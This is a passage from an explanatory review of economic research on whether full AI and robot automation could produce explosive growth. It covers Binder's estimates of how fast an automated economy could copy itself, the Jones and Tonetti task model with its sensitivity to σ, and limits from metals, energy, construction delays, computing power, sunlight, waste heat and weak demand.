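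Doubling in 1.2 years means growth of about 75 percent a year. Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows. Robots and computing hardly matter at the assumed costs, because most of the capital is ordinary machines and buildings. Binder also uses coarser data for 18 rich countries, leaving out Britain and Ireland because of problems with their figures. Binder finds from these data that economies would double in 1.0 to 1.8 years if labour were free.

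In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar had already estimated that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. This rate belongs to the second of their three stages, when robots replace human workers. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, and in the third, microscopic machines reproduce within days or weeks. The two estimates agree, which is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but both assume that robots can do every physical job.

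### Why the result exceeds the simple arithmetic

For the growth formula to give the rate Binder calculates for current plant use, B would have to be about 0.6, assuming all output is saved and 5 percent of capital wears out. The worked example has a B of 0.4.

Most of the difference comes from what the economy produces. Suppose people in the two-industry economy also have $200 of machines in restaurants. Of the $100 of new machines, $40 must now replace machines that wear out, which leaves $60 to add to a stock of $400, so growth is 15 percent. If all the additional machines go into making machines and steel, restaurants become a shrinking share of the economy, and growth approaches 40 percent.

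The US economy has far more homes, shops and offices than it would need for maximum growth. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction's share of output rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, machinery's from 1.1 to 17.1 percent and primary metals' from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. These industries produce capital, so their output can expand the economy further. Running plants for longer hours also raises output per machine.

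Binder holds each industry's production methods fixed, the opposite extreme from the easy substitution in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. But Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets firms adapt to cheap labour and expensive capital. They could drop the offices and cabs that only human workers need, build less durable machines, and return to older methods that use more workers and less equipment. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

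Part 3 also finds that the US self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947, because firms saved labour by using more capital per unit of output. The technical progress that made workers richer therefore reduced how fast an automated economy could copy itself. This supports the view that B would not rise without a change in the direction of technology. It also suggests that firms could raise B somewhat without inventing anything, by returning to 1940s methods, although nobody has tested how well those would work with robots.

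### Household consumption

People would not reinvest everything, so Binder estimates their consumption with a standard model in which households weigh spending now against being richer later. The growth rates below also include the effects of more expensive mining and energy and the time it takes to build factories.

| Use of existing plants | Yearly growth, everything reinvested | Yearly growth with household consumption |
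|---|---|---|
| As now | 57% | 26% |
| Full capacity during existing shifts | 73% | 35% |
| Day and night, with normal maintenance | 80% | 38% |
| Every hour of the week | 159% | 77% |

If plants run as they do now, growth falls slightly below the explosive threshold. So whether full automation with today's production methods would cause explosive growth depends partly on choices about saving and working hours, which can't be determined from engineering data.

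Binder suggests that competition could keep saving high. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years. But governments and voters might accept slower growth, especially if they expected to stay safe without outproducing their rivals.

Erdil and Besiroglu raise another difficulty, which is that AI workers add no new consumers. When the human population doubles, output can double by supplying the same goods to twice as many people, but with AI workers each person would have to consume far more. They reply that bringing everyone up to the living standards of the richest would multiply output many times without any new technology. New machines also count as output, so the economy could grow quickly for some time before household consumption caught up.

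### The years needed to shift towards heavy industry

The economy can grow at the self-reproduction rate only once it has the right mix of industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long reaching that mix would take if robots and AI could already do all work, a planner directed investment as well as possible, and consumption stayed at today's level. Binder uses the output of utilities to measure the size of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy and the energy supply is slow to expand.

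| Use of existing plants | Years until output of utilities doubles | Years until it quadruples | Years until it is eight times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Day and night, with normal maintenance | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them today compared with what rapid growth requires. Later doublings of utilities come faster as the economy approaches the mix of industries that grows fastest. Converting existing buildings and equipment to new uses would save a few months at most, since people still need most of them and homes are of little use for making machines.

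These paths require very high saving rates. With day-and-night operation and no rise in consumption, the share of output that people save passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. If people never save more than 50 percent, the first doubling takes 2.6 years, or 4.3 years if new capital takes six months to start producing. If they save at most 30 percent and new capital needs a year to start producing, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

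Even a small automated sector could eventually transform the economy. In a simpler calculation, Binder assumes that investors put a fixed share of GDP into a sector that builds only more of itself. Output doubles in about five years if the share is 13 percent, roughly what the United States spends on physical capital today, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1 percent. Exponential growth within the sector makes up for most of the difference in funding.

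These estimates are for the shortest possible transition, since real investors would need time to learn which automated factories work and to trust that demand would last. However, the starting point could be more favourable, because firms may have built many of the robots, data centres and machine factories before AI could do the last human jobs.

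## Growth when some tasks still need people

Machines will probably take over most work before they can do all of it. In the meantime, growth depends on how essential the remaining human tasks are to production and how quickly machines take them over. Economists usually analyse this with the task model, which explains how the need for workers can limit growth even when machines do almost everything.

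### The task model

In the task model, output depends on many essential tasks. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper, but one task is a poor substitute for another. A radiologist, for example, reads scans, examines patients and advises surgeons. Software may take over reading scans, but a hospital with unlimited scan reading still needs someone to advise the surgeons. Jones points out that there are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

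Jones and Tonetti trace the model to a 1998 paper by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which firms adopt machines once wages are high enough that machines are cheaper. In its simplest form, Zeira's model sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks at 1, so capital's share of income equals the share of tasks that machines do. But by Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in US business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent.

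Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1 instead. The table shows the effect in an economy where σ is 0.5, the workforce is constant, and machines can initially do as much work in total as people. Output starts at 1.

| Share of tasks machines do | Original machine capacity | 10 times the capacity | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 8 |
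| 90% | 0.6 | 5.5 | 28 | 50 |

If machines keep doing the same half of all tasks, even unlimited machine capacity only doubles output. Automating more tasks without adding capacity lowers output because the same machines have to cover more work, so firms wouldn't do it. Large gains require both more automation and more capacity. As machines take over more tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets more labour.

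### Baumol's cost disease

As in the earlier two-input example with σ = 0.5, the cost share of human tasks in the first row rises from 50 to 99 percent as machine capacity grows a hundredfold. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, using the performing arts as an example. A string quartet needs as many musicians today as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or they would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, even though musicians are no less productive.

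In Baumol's cost disease, activities that improve slowly take up a rising share of spending, which pulls overall growth toward the rate of the slowest input. This doesn't make society poorer, since cheaper goods let it afford more concerts too. Automation counteracts the slowdown by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. Growth can stay steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, because this shift keeps offsetting the drag from the slow tasks.

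### Measuring seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use the task model to estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth. Official statistics provide output, capital, hours worked and income shares, but they don't record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the historical literature. The tool listed about 150 essential tasks that people could in principle perform and that existed throughout the period, then estimated what percentage of each task machines did in each decade.

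Averaging over the tasks gives the rise from 33 to 81 percent. The share left to people therefore fell by about 1.7 percent a year. The rest of the calculation for private business has three steps:

- With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on 1.7 percent fewer tasks each year raises the productivity of labour by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year.
- Labour-augmenting technology, the A in Solow's model, actually grew by 2.3 percent a year. Concentration explains all of it, which leaves −0.1 percent for workers getting better at particular tasks and for every other source of TFP growth.
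- TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so improving machines must have supplied the other 1.3 points. Machines account for only about 35 percent of costs, which means they must have improved roughly 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers.

Workers' measured improvement is small partly because the official data already count better schooling as extra labour. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that today's graduates, without a computer, are much better at inverting matrices than graduates were in 1950.

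The 3.6 points are a minimum if newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. In the five individual industries they study, machines' lead over workers ranges from 3.2 points a year in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

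Automating a task adds nothing to output at the moment of the switch, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at their actual pace. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, and further improvements would have added little to output. At least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

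### How firm the 87 percent is

| Assumptions | Machines' yearly lead over workers, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.5, automation rate halved | 1.2 points | 45% |
| σ = 0.3, automation rate halved | 0.1 points | Not given |

A loss of more than 100 percent means productivity would have fallen. The fourth row comes from the slides for Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, which used 0.5 as the standard value of σ.

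The estimates depend on the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, so an error in ChatGPT's figures can distort them as much as an error in σ. If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two and σ is 0.3, machines' measured lead over workers almost disappears. Jones and Tonetti don't report the loss from freezing automation in that case, but it could be close to zero. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure its margin of error, but that would not reveal a bias common to every run.

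Some of their evidence doesn't rely on ChatGPT. In ordinary growth accounting with separate terms for capital and labour, the productivity of US business capital fell by about 1 percent a year after 1950, as Alwyn Young had already found. This decline is hard to explain if capital always does the same tasks, because machines have improved. It makes sense if firms have been spreading their machines over more and more tasks. The evidence therefore supports the claim that automation mattered a great deal, but the figure of 87 percent is too precise.

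### What perfect automation of some tasks would add

The same model gives a simple formula for the effect of doing some tasks infinitely well. When σ is below 1, each group of tasks contributes a term to the production function, and its term as a fraction of the total equals its cost share. If software accounts for 2 percent of GDP, its term is 0.02 and everything else adds up to 0.98. As software becomes unlimited, its term shrinks to zero and the total falls from 1 to 0.98. Output equals this total raised to the power −σ/(1−σ), so it rises by a factor of

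(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the cost share of the perfectly automated tasks. (This is the earlier ceiling for a fixed input, with 1 − s as the fixed input's share.)

At σ = 0.3 the exponent is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by (1/0.98)^0.43, a gain of 0.9 percent. For cognitive work (anything a person could do remotely with a computer), Jones and Tonetti assume a cost share of one third, half of what the economy pays to labour. Making it unlimited and free would raise GDP by (1/0.667)^0.43, a gain of 19 percent (they give 18). Spread over a decade, this would add a little under 2 percentage points a year to growth, which would then return to its old rate.

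| σ | Gain from perfect software | Gain from perfect cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, which means that the displaced cognitive workers produce nothing. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double. At σ = 0.3, the gain would then be 48 percent instead of 19. Many programmers would make poor electricians, at least at first, so the true figure is probably in between. The formula also leaves out any effect on research, which Jones and Tonetti add in their simulations, and any extra investment.

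Jones has since made a similar calculation in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs. Perfectly automating that labour again raises GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). With this larger share, the formula gives 19 percent only if σ is about 0.2. If σ were 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

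### The evidence on σ across tasks

No one has directly measured the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ). Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour, which they regard as an upper limit. When wages rise, firms can use less labour by shifting away from labour-intensive tasks and by automating some of them. Estimates of the capital-labour elasticity usually capture both responses, while σ captures only the first.

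Published estimates of the capital-labour elasticity are mostly below 1. Besides Young's estimate above, Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from a 2022 review of many studies and a range of 0.5 to 0.7 from another paper. These estimates make a value above 1 unlikely, but we cannot tell from them whether it is closer to 0.2 or 0.5. Jones and Tonetti lowered their value from 0.5 in January 2026 to 0.3 in March, which cut the estimated gain from perfect cognitive work by more than half.

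They also look at what happened when computing became extremely cheap. The share of US business income paid to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their costs on it.

This is fairly good evidence that computing and firms' other inputs have been poor substitutes for each other. It is weaker evidence about AI that takes over new tasks, because a machine that does more kinds of work can earn a larger share of income even if σ is very low. The rise in the late 1990s, when firms were finding many new uses for computers, may have been an example.

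### Simulating the next decades

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the task model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve workers, so machines become the cheaper option in more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research.

They run this model with two sets of values. The first continues the pattern of US business since 1950, in which machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. The second assumes that machines across the whole economy improve as they did in the computer industry, where the difference was 9.5 points.

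| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy automates like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person in 2020, when the simulation starts | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth accelerates slowly in both cases. In the second, even an economy in which every machine improves like a computer takes about 40 years to explode, because the tasks that still need workers limit growth until machines have taken over nearly all of them. The scenario's dates are already wrong, since growth in 2020 was far below 4.2 percent, so it is more useful as an estimate of how long an explosion would take once automation had sped up that much. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the fast scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running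 exponential improvement in computer chips. Growth also rises faster in that version, reaching 13 percent by 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, as in the rule from Cunningham and colleagues. Jones and Tonetti call this strength Φ, and growth explodes if it is above 1. They show that it is roughly

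Φ ≈ (workers' own improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / total output growth

For past patterns, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. For computing, where the automation rate is about 4 percent, it is about 2.

The more exact value of Φ for past patterns is 0.95, which is so close to 1 that small errors in it have huge effects on long-run growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, output per person eventually grows by Φ/(1−Φ) percent a year. That is 19 percent when Φ is 0.95 and 9 percent when it is 0.90. In the January version, with σ at 0.5, Φ was 1.4 and growth exploded, although a rough calculation put the explosion 178 years away. The forecast for the next few decades hardly changed between the two versions. Income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January version and 13 percent in the March version. The model's forecasts are therefore fairly stable for the near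 future, if automation continues as before, but provide almost no information about the next century.

### The last 3 percent of tasks

Jones and Tonetti run each scenario with three endings. In one, machines can eventually do everything, and output becomes infinite. In another, people always keep some work, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. In the last, 3 percent of tasks can never be automated. Labour's share of income then approaches 100 percent, and growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. If past patterns continue, the three paths look the same for about 75 years.

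If 3 percent of tasks always needed people, output could not become infinite, but it could still grow enormously. People now do about 19 percent of tasks by Jones and Tonetti's count. If machines did the other 97 percent without limit and everyone worked on the last 3 percent, their formulas imply that output per person would be about 18 times today's, even if workers did not improve. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would take 11 years to get there. Growth could therefore be explosive for a decade even if some tasks always needed people, provided that the other tasks were automated fast enough. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year requires machines to take over about 17 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical rate.

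Physical work is an obvious candidate for the last tasks to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines can take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. The ten-million-fold gap is a rough guess, so the dates are only illustrative. Bara also sets σ between the two kinds of work at 1. People then receive half of all income for as long as they do the physical work, but output keeps growing at about half the rate of computing power. If σ were 0.3, the same human tasks would eventually bring growth close to a halt. Growth therefore depends more on how hard it is to increase output without more human work than on whether some tasks still need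 people.

### Whether the past is a guide to σ and the pace of automation

Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, so they reflect little or no recent AI. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer among the weak links, and expects general-purpose robots to match typical workers around 2030. On that view, growth would reach at least 30 percent by 2040.

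Jones and Tonetti think some tasks will need people for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones also notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Bayesian Investor replies that robots now learn general skills, while earlier machines had to be built for one task at a time. They disagree mainly about how fast automation will go, and the historical rate can't resolve this if the technology is now fundamentally different.

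*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises the model for assuming that each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, when inventors would have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks. This objection is weaker than it looks, because inventors had the same reasons throughout the twentieth century, and the historical automation rate already reflects their efforts. Coey's stronger point is about AI research. The model has a single stock of ideas, so AI that improves AI has no special role and can speed up research only by first raising the output of the whole economy.

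Coey also suggests that people and machines may work together within a task. Jones and Tonetti assume that better computers don't make workers more productive at the tasks people still perform. If AI made electricians, and everyone else doing the last human tasks, 3 percent more productive each year, long-run growth in output per person would be 3 percent a year instead of 0.5 percent. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

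The elasticity between workers and AI, which is different from the elasticity across tasks, may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) treats training an AI system as a large fixed cost, so automation is profitable first where firms can use the system on a large scale. When the model is applied to computer vision, the elasticity falls from above 1 to below 1, and labour's share of income falls and then recovers. If this result holds more widely, early experience with AI will make workers look easier to replace than they later turn out to be.

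### Automated sectors that grow by themselves

At σ = 0.5, the gain formula reduces to 1/(1−s), so automating half of the economy can at most double output. The January 2026 LessWrong post *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* objects that this limit assumes every part of the economy must expand together, as in a single production line. Producing ten times as much steel need not require ten times as many lawsuits. If mines, machine shops and robot factories could supply nearly all of one another's needs, they could expand without hospitals or law firms growing as fast.

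Jones and Tonetti's model rules this out by assuming that every task goes into a single final product. Binder's calculations for an automated economy show that the industries that make machines could grow very fast if they needed no workers. So the objection is serious, but its strength depends on how close to self-sufficient such a group of industries could become.

One commenter objects that nearly every product depends on steel, concrete, copper and many other staples within about three steps of its supply chain. An independent automated sector would therefore have to contain most of a large country's industries. Commenters also discuss jobs that have been hard for robots, such as handling cloth and fitting flexible wiring. The post's author suggests redesigning products to avoid these jobs, and thinks a stripped-down industrial core could be far smaller than today's manufacturing sector.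 But the author accepts that the 1/(1−s) limit holds until the automated industries can supply one another.

Even a self-sufficient sector might add less to GDP than its own growth suggests. Suppose industries that account for 10 percent of output begin to grow by 30 percent a year, while everything else grows by 2 percent. After ten years, total output has risen by 148 percent if the fast-growing industries' products can fully replace everything else that people buy. If σ between the two groups is 0.5, it has risen by only 34 percent, compared with 22 percent if everything had grown at 2 percent. In that case, the price of the abundant products falls so far that they make up only 1 percent of spending. To add more to GDP, the automated sector would have to make things that people or investors keep wanting more of, or take over more of what the other sectors do.

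### New goods and shifts in spending

Consumers could also move their spending towards whatever AI makes cheap, including products that don't exist yet. Jones and Tonetti's list contains only tasks that people already performed in 1950. They explain that when all tasks are essential, adding another can lower output by creating one more weak link, so they treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti report that a version in which inventors create new goods made many of the same predictions, but they leave a full treatment to later research.

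The evidence so far supports them. Since 2000, firms have introduced many digital products, yet the share of business income paid to computing equipment has fallen. Spending has also shifted towards services that need many workers. One commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argues that people want a fairly balanced mix of goods and services, and will buy only a limited amount more of whatever becomes cheap.

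But past consumers had no machines that could cook, teach or care for the sick as well as a person. If such machines existed, spending on those services could keep rising without requiring more workers. Some buyers would still pay for a human musician or nurse, and those jobs could take a large share of income. They would hold back growth only if people refused to accept more of anything else in place of human services.

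## Which inputs could limit an economy without human labour

When human labour no longer limits output, growth depends on whichever other essential input is hardest to expand. A fixed supply of sunlight might cap output, whereas slow construction would only lower its growth rate. A shortage of power equipment would delay growth until manufacturers caught up.

### Metals

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how much an automated economy's growth would slow if miners needed more capital for each tonne they extract. The calculation assumes that the economy runs its plants day and night and reinvests everything. If mining needs as much capital per tonne as it does now, the economy doubles every 10.6 months. The table shows the doubling time in months if mining needs more.

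| Sector affected | Twice the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| Oil and gas | 11.4 | 14 | 20 | 36 |
| All mining | 12.0 | 17 | 26 | 50 |

Metals do little to limit growth because mining them uses a small share of the economy's capital. Also, the main metal needed for fast growth is steel, and iron ore is plentiful.

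Copper has the tightest supply of the common metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of machines and buildings would take roughly the same amount again. Binder cites estimates of 5 to 6 billion tonnes for all copper resources, including undiscovered ones. That is enough for seven or eight times today's stock, or about three doublings. Ores with less than about 0.1 percent copper hold it inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But manufacturers could switch to aluminium, which makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium wire that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much, so a copper shortage would raise costs without capping output.

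### Energy supply

Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, enough for one doubling but not two. Natural gas could support about three doublings. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

The economy would therefore have to change its energy supply while growing. Binder's growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.79 means growth of about 120 percent over a year.

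| Energy supply | Growth rate | Months to double |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 14 |
| Nuclear power at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 |
| Solar power with four hours of battery storage at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 |

Solar and nuclear power slow growth because they need more equipment for each unit of electricity, so the economy must spend more of its output building power supplies. Each row assumes one source supplies the entire grid. A mixture might allow faster growth, but a mainly solar grid would need more batteries or some backup, because four hours of storage would not cover a cloudy week.

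These rates don't account for delays or household consumption. Binder's overall estimate, which includes both, is that the economy would grow 38 percent a year if plants ran day and night. But it allows for depleted mines and the switch from fossil fuels only by doubling the cost of mining, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Starting instead from the solar and nuclear rates, with similar allowances for delays and consumption, gives growth of roughly 22 to 25 percent a year. The energy transition could therefore keep growth below the explosive threshold of 30 percent, unless plants ran even longer hours or technology improved.

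### Construction time

A half-built factory produces nothing, and in an economy that could double in under a year, machines and materials tied up in one for a year could have more than doubled if used elsewhere. On average they wait only about half the construction time, because builders don't need all the materials on the first day. The table gives Binder's doubling times in months, with fossil fuels at today's costs.

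| Average wait for buildings | Equipment works at once | Equipment waits 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| 3 months | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| 6 months | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| 1 year | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| 2 years | 17.0 | 18.1 |

An average wait of two years corresponds to projects that take about four years. Most factories take one or two years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Delays slow growth but don't stop it, partly because an economy that grows more slowly loses less by waiting.

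Shortages of equipment already cause delays. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that companies building AI data centres face growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. Makers of gas turbines for liquefied natural gas plants had order backlogs of three to five years. The BIS calls the data-centre shortages temporary, and manufacturers can relieve them by building more factories. But a five-year backlog would seriously hinder an economy from doubling every 18 months.

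### Computing power

Restrepo treats computing power as the input that eventually sets the pace of growth. In his model, people and computers can both do every kind of work, and replacing a person takes a fixed amount of computing power that depends on the kind of work. A kind of work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. All other work is supplementary.

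If people alone did one kind of bottleneck work, its value would keep rising as the rest of the economy grew. Replacing those people with computers would eventually be worthwhile, however much computing power it took, so computers end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work.

Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of design and one of building. A unit of design needs 1 unit of computing power and a unit of building needs 3, so 400 units of computing power produce 100 units of output. If 20 people each do one unit of building, they save 60 units of computing power, which is enough to produce 15 more units of output. With 4,000 units of computing power, the computers produce 1,000 units of output and the people still add only 15, so output ends up growing at the same rate as computing power.

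Growth is faster if computers also do research. If ideas get harder to find at a rate β, the growth rate of technology eventually equals the growth rate of computing power divided by β. If β is 2 and computing power grows by 20 percent a year, technology grows by 10 percent and output by about 30 percent. Restrepo finds no growth explosion, but this result depends on taking the growth of computing power as given. If output were invested in more computers, growth could keep accelerating.

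How tight this limit would be depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes 10^15 operations a second, while Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. On Binder's assumption, the data-centre capacity needed to replace one worker costs about $3,300. At the top of Restrepo's range it would cost $3.3 million, several times the value of the other capital that a US worker uses today. If hardware prices kept halving every two and a half years, this thousandfold difference would disappear in 25 years, so even the worst case would be a long delay rather than a permanent limit. The lower figure looks more plausible for cognitive work, since Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that one AI company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on the computers it already has.

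Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54, about 110 doublings away. Energy would run short much earlier on Earth. A current AI server does about 2.5 trillion operations per joule of electricity. Even if people used all the sunlight the Earth absorbs to run such servers, capacity would double only about 28 times.

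If computing power stopped growing, human labour could become a limit again. Bara shows that people would then keep doing any essential physical task that needed more computing power to automate than the economy could supply.

### Land, sunlight and waste heat

Physicist Tom Murphy's post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011) calculates how long energy use could keep growing. Murphy starts from world energy use of 12 terawatts and assumes growth of 2.3 percent a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. US energy use has grown faster, by 2.9 percent a year since 1650.

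The Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, and land covers 28 percent of its surface. Covering all of that land with solar panels that are 20 percent efficient would supply about 7,000 terawatts, almost 600 times Murphy's starting figure. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, it would increase tenfold in 8.8 years instead of 100, and would reach every limit about eleven times sooner.

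| Energy source | Doublings | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 6 | 175 | 15 |
| Solar panels on all land | 9 | 275 | 24 |
| The same, but 100% efficient | 11–12 | 345 | 30 |
| Perfect panels on land and sea | 13 | 400 | 35 |
| The Sun's entire output | 43 | 1,300 | 115 |
| The entire output of the Milky Way | 83 | 2,500 | 220 |

The first row is more realistic than the second because covering all land with solar panels would leave nowhere to grow food, as Murphy notes in the longer text of Resilience's *Galactic-scale energy*. The figure for the Sun comes from UC San Diego's account of Murphy's later work, which starts from 18 terawatts. Using the same starting point for the earlier rows would lower them by about half a doubling. The last row is impossible at 30 percent growth because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

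Nuclear fusion, or solar power beamed down from space, would avoid the limit on sunlight but would add heat to the planet. The heat that a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1 percent more heat makes the Earth about 0.25 percent hotter, or 0.7°C. Waste heat would reach 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs at about 1,200 terawatts. Reaching that level from Murphy's starting point would take between six and seven doublings, or about 18 years at 30 percent growth. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway.

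Murphy uses the calculation to show that growth in energy use has to end, though he calls its assumptions "deeply flawed". A critical reply on the economics blog Noahpinion accepts his basic argument. It is harder to say how far output could grow after energy use stops growing.

### How much efficiency can add

In *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022), Murphy uses lighting as an example. Over about 500 years, the move from candles to LEDs made lighting 1,000 times more efficient, or about ten doublings. LEDs already turn about 30 percent of their energy into light, so their efficiency can at most triple.

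This limits the amount of light per unit of energy but not the value of what people do with the light. If energy starts at 5 percent of costs and its supply is fixed, output can double about four to eight more times under the earlier formula, for an elasticity of substitution (σ) between 0.5 and 0.65. But nobody has observed an economy grow nearly that much on a fixed energy supply.

Gradual efficiency gains help much less when growth is fast. If output per unit of energy rises by 1 percent a year, it rises about 50-fold in 400 years but only 1.4-fold in 35 years. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would therefore use up its energy supply before efficiency gains could help much, unless AI sped up those gains too.

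### Whether anyone would buy the output

Firms automate tasks because they expect to sell what the machines produce. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, which could leave the consumer market too small to reward further innovation in AI.

The BIS annual report describes simulations with Rungcharoenkitkul's model. In the model, workers and owners of capital spend different shares of their income, and firms automate another task only if they expect to profit from it. If labour remains the limit, output grows by 2 percent a year. If AI becomes a self-reinforcing source of growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero and growth accelerates. If demand becomes the bottleneck, growth first rises, then falls below 2 percent as automation stalls.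 The outcome depends on how much AI profits rely on consumer spending, how quickly competition reduces those profits and how soon AI products become obsolete, all of which are uncertain.

If output grows enough, consumption can fall as a share of income without the market shrinking. Suppose workers spend all their income and owners spend half. If labour's share falls from 60 to 20 percent, consumption falls from 80 to 60 percent of output. Once output has grown by a third, total consumption is as large as before. The Foundation for American Innovation compares investment without enough customers to China's ghost cities, but also treats weak demand as a short-run problem that governments and central banks can manage.

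Imas works through several models in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and finds that output would shrink only under extreme assumptions. Weak demand could still keep growth near the bottom of current forecasts, though policy could counteract the weak demand. Restrepo suggests sharing the gains from AI through a universal income or public ownership of computing power. Either would also give more people money to spend.

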